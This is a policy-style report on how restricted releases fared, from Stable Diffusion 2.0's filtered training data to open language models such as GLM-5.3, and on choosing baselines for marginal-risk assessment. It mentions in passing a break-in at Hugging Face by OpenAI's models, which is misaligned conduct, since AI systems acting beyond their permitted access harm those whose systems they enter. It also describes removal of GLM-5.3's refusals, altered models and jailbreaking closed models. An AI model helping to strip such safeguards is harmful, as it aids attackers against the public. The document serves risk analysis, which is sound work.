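Mostaque said the filter was meant to protect children. A model that can draw both children and pornography can combine the two, so he said on the chat service Discord that the developer of an open model has to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw". (NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and mostly means sexual content.) Users suspected that Stability AI had also made it harder to copy artists because it feared lawsuits. Mostaque didn't answer when The Verge asked about this, but Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought the users' suspicion was reasonable.

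Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. Others pointed out that anyone could train the missing material back in, and that the new release did not affect the old one. Mostaque agreed that people could add what they liked, and compared the model to a pizza base.

Users also had complaints unrelated to nudity. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of fast.ai, a teaching group, one early tester found prompting "very different from before". Another joked about having just spent five hours fine-tuning version 1.5.

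### What people used afterwards

The most useful counts come from Civitai, a site where people share customised image models. Most of these are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a base model to produce a particular person, style or subject. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the models that Civitai tags as adult and gives their ratio to all the others. The last column of the table is calculated from that ratio.

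| Base model | Filtering of sexual images | Text encoder | Adult models on Civitai | Other models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August to October 2022) | Light | OpenAI's CLIP | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November to December 2022) | Strict in 2.0, looser in 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 186 | About 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | OpenAI's CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

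The gap was even wider for adult images. Three explicit search terms returned at least 179,345 results for images made with 1.x and 128 for images made with 2.x.

Creators made about 200 times as many adult models for 1.x as for 2.x, and about 80 times as many other models. If the filter had put off only people who wanted sexual images, the gap in other models should have been much smaller. Most of the gap in adult models therefore reflects a general rejection of 2.x, and adult content accounts for a further factor of only about 2.5.

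The 186 adult models also show that hardly anyone published a version of 2.0 with the missing ability trained back in, although users had said at the time that they could do this. Few people had a reason to, since 1.5 was available for free.

There was demand for adult images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), which analysed over 40 million images posted to Civitai, cites an earlier finding that the adult share rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024.

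Civitai's users aren't typical of everyone who downloads these models. On Hugging Face, which has a broader audience of developers, the page for version 1.5 had 10,700 likes in May 2024. The page for 2.0 had 1,840 by December, and Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* had 3,950 by March 2025. Together, the two filtered versions had over half as many likes as 1.5, but only about 1% as many models on Civitai. The 2.x pages had a few more months to collect likes, but that can't explain such a large difference between the two sites.

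### The copies that outlasted the original

Runway deleted 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Other users uploaded copies, and the main one was online by 7 September.

The deletion doesn't seem to have reduced use much. *Deepfakes on Demand*, published in May 2025, reported over three million downloads a month for the 1.5 base model. FLUX.1-dev, a much newer model from the German company Black Forest Labs, had 1.1 million. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million monthly downloads for the main copy of 1.5. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so the number of users is certainly much smaller. But a great deal of software still relied on 1.5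 three years after the release of 2.0.

Customised models have also remained available after hosting sites removed them. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 8,318 models listed on an archive site, all of which it had classed as made for harmful uses. Civitai had removed 997 of them, but all 997 were still publicly accessible through the archive.

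### Other reasons to stay with 1.5

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced adult use, but acknowledge that changes to the architecture or users' preferences may have contributed.

One likely reason users stayed with 1.5 is that 2.0 made worse pictures of people. Stability AI said its strict filter had removed too many images of people from the training data. The filter did this mainly through false positives, so a more accurate classifier might have removed the pornography without losing users who wanted ordinary portraits.

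The new text encoder had nothing to do with sexual content, and it made familiar prompts and names stop working. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called it the most relevant change in the release. The new encoder and training from scratch also made add-ons for 1.5 incompatible with 2.0. Users who started again with 2.0 didn't get a bigger model, since the network that draws the picture had the same number of parameters as in 1.5, according to Stability AI's release notes, copied on GitLink.

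Existing add-ons probably mattered less at first than later. Version 1.5 was only five weeks old when 2.0 came out, and Civitai opened that November, so creators could have chosen 2.0 for nearly everything on the site. But each add-on for 1.5 gave the next user another reason to choose it, so a modest early preference could have grown into a gap of 100 to 1.

Version 2.1 is a partial test of whether the strict filter kept users away, because it loosened the filter but kept the new encoder. If the strict filter had been the main problem, many users should have moved to 2.1, but Civitai's combined figures for 2.0 and 2.1 show that few did. This is evidence that the strict filter wasn't the only cause. Filtering may still have contributed, since 2.1 still excluded the most explicit images and many users may already have made up their minds. A proper test would need two models that differ only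 in their filtering, released on the same day.

### Whether better models drew users away

SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, did attract many users. It was bigger than 1.5 and produced better pictures. Add-ons for 1.5 didn't work with it, but people made new ones. So existing add-ons don't keep users on an old model for long when a new one is clearly better and does what they want.

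SDXL's success is harder to interpret as evidence about filtering. Stability AI doesn't say in its technical report whether it removed adult images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude, partly from how many people use SDXL for adult content, that the company appears to have gone back to training on them. They may well be right, but it would then be circular to cite SDXL as proof that unfiltered models attract such use. SDXL also brought back OpenAI's text encoder alongside a new one, so if Stability AI did stop filtering, it reversed both unpopular changes at once.

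More recently, Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models on eight sites that were advertised by their makers for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters offered sexual content, and many imitated copyrighted characters. Of the 22,135 that named their base model, 64% used SDXL or a model derived from it, 22% used Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, and 8% used FLUX.1. Only 11 used Stable Diffusion 3.5, which came out in October 2024.

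Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest of the models tested in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), but only 55% of the images it produced from the test prompts were safe. For the least safe model, a community version, the figure was 18%. The low count for 3.5 suggests that quality alone won't win these users over to a newer, more restricted model. But Stability AI had also launched Stable Diffusion 3 with a restrictive licence, and users had ridiculed the distorted bodies in its images, so safety again wasn't the only difference.

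Alibaba's Z-Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 make a slightly better comparison because they came out within days of each other in late November 2025. By the end of May 2026, makers of harmful models had used Z-Image 830 times and FLUX.2 116 times. Black Forest Labs said it had filtered sexual material out of FLUX.2's training data and done further safety training. But far more people can run Z-Image at home, because it has six billion parameters and FLUX.2 has 32 billion.

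Video models fit the pattern less well. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all the training data for Wan 2.1 by NSFW score, but gave no threshold. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of its models for ten families of video model, the Wan 2.x family still accounted for 62% of the adult results and 41% of the ordinary ones. Mochi 1, whose developer mentions no filtering, accounted for 14% of the ordinary results and under 1% of the adult ones.

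A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence without a threshold or a test. Wan's popularity also suggests that if a nominally filtered model is good enough, people will adopt it and add whatever is missing. LoRAs, which make that fairly cheap, account for 95% of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found.

### Child abuse imagery

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported more than 3,200 suspected items of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. He called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and advised sites to stop distributing models based on it, where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures.

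LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, the same week Runway deleted 1.5. ABC News reports that Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. It also isn't enough for new models because, as Mostaque described, a model can produce abuse imagery without having been trained on any, by combining what it learned about children and about sex.

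The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of such abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. In January 2026 it gave full-year totals of 3,440 for 2025 and 13 for 2024, and said that the videos often showed real, recognisable children. That is an increase of 26,362%, which is so high largely because the 2024 total was so small.

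The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues note that these reports cover grooming guides and apps that undress people in photographs, as well as abuse images.

These totals count what people found and reported, which depends partly on how hard they looked. They also aren't broken down by model, so they can't show how much abuse the filter in 2.0 prevented. The filter probably prevented little, because an offender could keep using 1.5.

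Kamachee and colleagues argue against dismissing safeguards on these grounds. Many people who make fake sexual images of others are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may stop them. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one review found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison supports action by the sites that host models, because they can make an unrestricted version harder to find. It gives less support to the restrictions in 2.0, whose release did not make 1.5 any harder to find.

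Filtering each new generation of models can still limit the quality of what is available. If Stability AI had filtered SDXL as strictly as 2.0, people who wanted sexual images would have had to settle for 1.5's image quality or train the ability into SDXL themselves.

### What carries over to language models

Filtering training data removes an ability, so a user who wanted sexual images from 2.0 had to collect pictures and teach the model to make them. A language model with refusal training still has the ability, and a user only has to get past the refusals. 10a Labs counted 3,471 altered language models, far more than the 186 adult models for Stable Diffusion 2.x, though the two counts come from different sites and periods. Refusal training alone therefore gives users much less reason to stay with an older model than the filter in 2.0 did.

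A language model with filtered training data, such as gpt-oss, is the closer parallel to Stable Diffusion 2.0. Someone who wants the missing material on chemical or biological weapons could try to train it back in, but the Stable Diffusion case suggests that most would instead pick an open model that already has it.

Language-model users can also switch more easily, because a request in plain English works with almost any capable model and few people have add-ons that fit only one. Old language models also become outdated faster, at least for difficult tasks. A picture from 1.5 may still be good enough for someone making abusive images, whereas no open language model from 2022 could write a browser exploit. So for hacking, a better language model with removable refusals will probably attract users that a better image model with a strict filter would not. The experience with 1.5 is more relevant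 to fraud or harassment, where an old model may be good enough.

A model's size affects how long it stays in use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion parameters and runs on an ordinary graphics card, so its users don't need a host. People who rely on a host to run a model as large as Kimi K3 lose easy access if hosts replace it with a newer one. The weights would still be in circulation, which is why a deleted model can remain part of the baseline for a risk assessment.

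An assessor can repeat the Civitai comparison for language models by counting harmful and ordinary derivatives of each release separately. If both fall after a developer adds safeguards, users probably disliked something else about the release. If only the harmful ones fall, the safeguards are the more likely cause, and the assessor should check whether people are building those derivatives on an older or less restricted model instead.

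## Setting the baseline in a marginal-risk assessment

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. The baseline is what the assessor assumes people already have, such as earlier open-weight models, closed models they can trick into helping, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. The choice of baseline can change whether a release looks harmless or dangerous, so an assessment is hard to check unless the assessor states the baseline.

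### The Kapoor framework and the NTIA report

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought most research on misuse had shown what people could do with an open model, but not what the same people could have done without it. In a 2023 exercise by Gopal and colleagues, for example, participants looked for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus with help from an altered Llama 2, but no comparison group used only a search engine.

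The framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can do without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

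Kapoor and co-authors applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk to be low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, and defenders could use the same AI models to find flaws first. Kapoor and co-authors judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had made the images much easier to produce and the defences were weak.

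The conclusion about hacking is out of date. GLM-5.3 can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which a fuzzer can't do, so repeating the fourth step today would produce a different result.

The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. These are the risks and benefits that open weights add to those of closed models and other technologies. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

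NTIA saw the comparison as a way to avoid regulating open models more strictly than other systems with similar risks and benefits. But it added that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. A developer that defends a release only by pointing to a rival's unsafe model makes the inference NTIA rejected.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, is a detailed example of assessing marginal risk for a real release decision. Because anyone can alter a downloaded model, the researchers tested versions they had made as capable as they could in biology and hacking, rather than relying on the version they planned to publish.

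The biology tests mostly covered practical laboratory knowledge. One had 108 questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the median PhD scientist had scored 42% on it. Another had three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. The researchers tested hacking with simulated networks and with puzzles in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models, but on most of the biology tests an existing open model came close to it. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models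 could do.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss special training but tested the rival models largely as their developers had released them. This probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, which would have been even smaller if the rivals had received the same training.

This conclusion depended little on safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that one implementation of data filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, although filtering had reduced dangerous biological knowledge in other models.

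The conclusion about gpt-oss is even more secure for hacking now, because much stronger open models are available. For biology, nobody has published a current comparison. OpenAI's worst-case figures may also be too low by today's standards, because training methods have improved. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score for writing exploits between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through further training alone, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company hadn't intended such a large increase. If a developer can do that partly by accident, one team's attempt to reach a model's maximum capability sets only a lower limit on it.

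OpenAI couldn't rely on the 2025 result for a new open model, however. In 2025 both comparisons led to the same conclusion, because gpt-oss was below the "High" threshold and close to existing open models. OpenAI had already begun to treat its closed product ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July. An open model with similar abilities could now add little to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 in some domain and still be above OpenAI's threshold. The company would then have to decide whether the threshold or the comparison with existing models takes priority.

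### What developers' rules say about other developers' models

Several companies have written rules for what to do if a rival releases something dangerous first. They revise these rules often, so a reviewer should check for a newer version before relying on a clause.

| Document and version | Operative words | Effect of another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, under conditions |
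| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (February 2025) | "uniquely enable" | Existing tools count when Meta decides whether a model crosses its top risk level |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Google DeepMind may not adopt a measure if others don't |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
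| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | "safe reference model" | A comparable model can reduce the assessment work, but only if its own risks are acceptable |

OpenAI's clause is the most specific. It applies when OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI changes its own requirements in response, it must acknowledge this publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This stops two companies from taking turns to undercut each other. The clause doesn't specify how much more protective the safeguards must be, and slightly better refusals would add little protection to a model whose weights anyone can alter.

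Meta's framework includes the baseline in its definition of danger. It covers catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning people couldn't already cause them at that scale or cost with existing tools and resources. A model reaches the top risk level if it would uniquely enable one of these outcomes. A capable open model from another company can therefore move Meta's next model below that level, even though Meta's model hasn't changed.

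Google DeepMind argues that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. That is reasonable for protection against theft, since a thief can steal from the least secure company. But the clause contains no test of how much risk Google DeepMind would add by withholding such protections.

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Other companies' behaviour thus affects the policy's structure as well as its exceptions.

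The EU's code is the strictest about which models can serve as a baseline. A developer can use a reference model only if the developer has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A reference model released after the code's publication must also have gone through the code's full risk assessment process. A developer therefore cannot use a rival's reckless release to justify accepting more risk under this provision.

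An assessor can also use fixed limits instead of a comparison. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models in seven areas of risk against set thresholds. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means that development or deployment should stop. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. A rival's release can't change these limits, but whoever sets them has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and may stop a release that would not have added to the overall risk.

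### What a safeguard prevents when an equal model has none

A developer could argue that refusals on a new model would prevent almost no harm if an equally capable one without them is already free. The argument depends on how many people switch. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse the new model and its refusals stop 600 of them. If no alternative exists, the safeguard prevents 600 cases of misuse. If 70% of those people find the other model and switch to it, the safeguard prevents 180. It prevents none only if everyone switches:

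cases prevented = people stopped × (1 − share who switch)

Nobody has measured what share of users would switch to a less restricted language model. Users of Stable Diffusion overwhelmingly stayed with a less restricted version, but the restrictions were only one of several reasons. A criminal group that follows new releases would probably switch at once. A teenager who asks a chatbot for something cruel may never look for another one, and many people use whatever model an app has chosen for them. A model's default safeguards matter a good deal for these users, even if they make no difference to a skilled attacker.

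"Equally capable" also has to mean equally capable at the task being assessed. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tie at 60 points on Artificial Analysis' general index, but Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 more than 20 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. A developer who chose Kimi K3 as "the best open model" would set a much lower baseline for exploits than one who chose GLM-5.3, and the general index gives no basis for choosing between them.

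The argument fails completely for a model that leads in a dangerous domain, because misusers have no comparable model to switch to. An assessor should count an equally capable closed model as an alternative only to the extent that misusers can get its help, through jailbreaks, stolen accounts or poor monitoring.

### How small steps add up

Each developer can compare its model with the last release, find a small difference and publish. The next developer then starts from a higher baseline. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that scores less than ten points above the best existing open model on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 would have passed, because it scored 7.8 points more than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 would have failed, at 22.2 points above Kimi K3. But the reviewer would approve six successive releases that each improved the score by five points, and together they would also raise it from 24% to 54%.

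Developers can reply that no single company is at fault for this, because if one withheld its model, another would probably publish something similar and the total risk would be about the same. This may be true of the fifth release in a crowded field, but it can't be true of the first release at each new level of capability. It is also a better argument for rules that bind all developers than for approving each release.

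Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents drift. The assessor keeps the scores of the models available on that date and compares every new release with them. The comparison becomes less realistic over time because it ignores newer models that people can already download, as well as the flaws defenders have patched and the better tools they have bought. A reviewer can use the moving baseline to see what one release adds and the fixed one to see how much all the releases since that date have added together.

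OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than its rival limits how far safeguards can fall from one developer to the next, but it doesn't address capabilities rising in small steps.

If two developers are about to publish equally strong models, each can cite the other's plans to claim that its own release adds no risk. The baseline should therefore include only models whose weights are already public. This also avoids counting models that developers have announced but may delay or cancel.

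### Benefits of open release

A list of misuse risks leaves out the benefits of openness. Casper and colleagues mention more widespread research and less concentrated power, and note that DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent power from becoming concentrated, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

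Defenders also benefit from open models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 after the break-in by OpenAI's models. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, in software that includes the Linux kernel. Supporters also compare open models to Linux, which a large community tests and patches. The comparison is imperfect because Linux users can install a maintainer's fix, but a developer has no way to repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

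A marginal-risk assessment has to use the same baseline for benefits and risks. If an equally capable open model already exists, a new release adds little for either attackers or defenders, since both could have used the existing one. A developer can't fairly claim that its model adds large benefits but no risk unless it differs from the existing model in some way that helps only defenders. NTIA avoided this error by looking at marginal benefits as well as marginal risks.

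In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a statement supporting open AI that 77 organisations signed. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* notes that Anthropic did not sign, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their public positions are closer than they seem, because someone can oppose a ban and still think a particular model should stay closed for a while.

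Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up. Casper and colleagues see it as a chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards before the weights are public. They list how to stage a release well as an open technical problem.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a short version of staged release when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave selected partners access and held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

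No equal open model existed, so Z.ai could not have defended the release by pointing to one. It instead cited the benefit to defenders, arguing that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models shouldn't control those tools. In *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, Knight (2026) wrote that the model could help companies secure their systems or end up in the hands of hackers.

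Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with near-state-of-the-art hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated. But Kimi K3 was the wrong model to judge by, because GLM-5.3 later achieved full code execution in the Japanese tests.

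Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs the model privately need no review. Z.ai had promised to keep the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

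A more basic problem was that the delay did not cover the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had already published Flash's weights, under a licence that allows almost any use, while the full model's weights were still due. Flash has 320 billion parameters and the full model has 753 billion. In the session Vonk described, Flash later turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit. An assessor examining a delayed release should check whether the developer has delayed the smaller versions too.

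Z.ai's two-week delay gave partners enough time to report problems but gave defenders little time to fix their systems. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview since April, and Fasano and colleagues say this helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. On Anthropic's measure of exploit writing, that lead lasted less than five months, and Z.ai's delay made up about a tenth of it. AISI similarly treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. The lag is useful only if defenders have that access and enough staff to use it.

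On 29 September Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 had given attackers considerably more hacking ability. The increase was real when measured against Kimi K3, but it is less clear that the weak safeguards caused most of it. Anthropic removed the model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, and altered copies were online within days of the release. Stronger refusals would mainly have stopped attackers who asked once and gave up, while the decision to publish the weights mattered more for the rest.

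After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert argued against critics of open models, saying they wrongly treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed and assumed that downloading weights was enough to reproduce a model's real-world effectiveness. 4o4-ai summarises the second point as being about the computing and tools an attacker also needs. Lambert's warning about cost was fair, but rented servers and ready-made agents have since made the obstacle smaller.

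In early October, Lambert had found no serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3, but by the end of the month he was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software that he took as a sign that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise. He also reported that emergency response teams were under strain, which he thought looked like the system working.

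Those events don't settle the dispute about GLM-5.3. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, and both attackers and defenders were also using closed models. To show marginal harm from the release, investigators would need to find attacks that used GLM-5.3 and establish that the same attackers couldn't have carried them out with Kimi K3 or a closed model. They could rarely do the second.

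### One release against four baselines

Suppose a company wants to publish a model called Heron in December 2026. Heron and its results are invented. The scores for existing models are those Z.ai reported in August, although a real assessor should test every model on the same set-up.

The assessor starts with the documents. Heron's model card describes refusal training for hacking but mentions none for biology, and the company doesn't plan to release a base model. In the refusal tests, Heron declines 27 of 30 openly malicious hacking questions and none of 20 exploit-building tasks. It answers most of the sensitive biology questions. A user who wants exploits therefore doesn't have to pay to remove the refusal training.

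The company then tests Heron's capabilities. Following OpenAI's example, it also tests a version with refusals removed and extra training in hacking, which scores 50% on ExploitBench. Heron has only 35 billion parameters, so a compressed copy runs on one consumer graphics card. There is no evidence yet on whether users would switch to Heron, so the assessor records that as unknown.

The company's rule for hacking is that a release "adds little" if it scores less than ten points above the baseline.

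| Baseline | Baseline score | Heron's difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model overall, if the assessor picks Kimi K3 | 32.2% | +17.8 points | Adds a lot |
| Best open model at writing exploits (GLM-5.3) | 54.4% | −4.4 points | Adds little |
| No AI at all, for a novice with a search engine | About 0% (assumed) | About +50 points | Adds a great deal |
| Best open model on 30 June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 24.4% | +25.6 points | Adds a lot |

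Heron's release passes against only one of the four baselines, GLM-5.3, which is the one a developer would be most likely to choose. GLM-5.3 is also the best of the four for judging what the release would add, because a capable attacker would use it if Heron didn't exist. Heron scored 4.4 points lower, but the test has only 41 tasks, so the difference is too small to show that Heron is weaker. Either way, Heron is no great improvement for that attacker.

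The verdict in the Kimi K3 row is misleading because it is based on a general ranking, while the question is about exploits. The comparison with no AI doesn't measure marginal risk, since people can already download other models. It is still useful for deciding how much total danger society should tolerate, and defenders need it to plan for what attackers can do. The June baseline shows that open models have improved a lot in under six months, and the company can't undo that by withholding Heron.

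Even the GLM-5.3 comparison is incomplete, because users have different hardware. GLM-5.3 needs three or four data-centre chips even when heavily compressed. Suppose the best existing model that fits on one consumer card scores 15%. Heron then adds 35 points for people who want to run everything at home, and they can use it without a host or cloud company seeing what they do. The assessor should report that Heron adds little for a group that can rent a server and a lot for someone using a gaming computer.

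The assessor needs a separate baseline for biology. Suppose specialists grade the models' answers about failed laboratory procedures and find 55% of Heron's correct, compared with 40% for the best existing open model. Heron would then be the strongest open model in that domain, and the availability of other models would not justify its weak refusals. Its answers still might not bring a novice much closer to a weapon, because the novice would also need materials and practical skill. The assessor would therefore want to test Heron with people doing harmless laboratory work before estimating the risk.

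The company could help defenders respond to part of the added hacking risk by giving software maintainers early access and checking that patches exist for the flaws Heron exploits most reliably. The biology result would be harder to address after release, because no update would reach the copies people had already downloaded.

A single download contains all of Heron's abilities, so the company can't release the hacking skills without the biology. On these results, the assessor should advise it to hold back the weights, offer Heron through its own servers for now, and retrain it with dangerous biological material filtered out of the training data. The assessor should report the home-user result to the decision-maker as a separate risk, alongside the benefit to small security teams.

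If another developer publishes an equally capable small model in January, Heron's advantage for home users will disappear. The assessor will then have to update that comparison but should leave the June row as it is.
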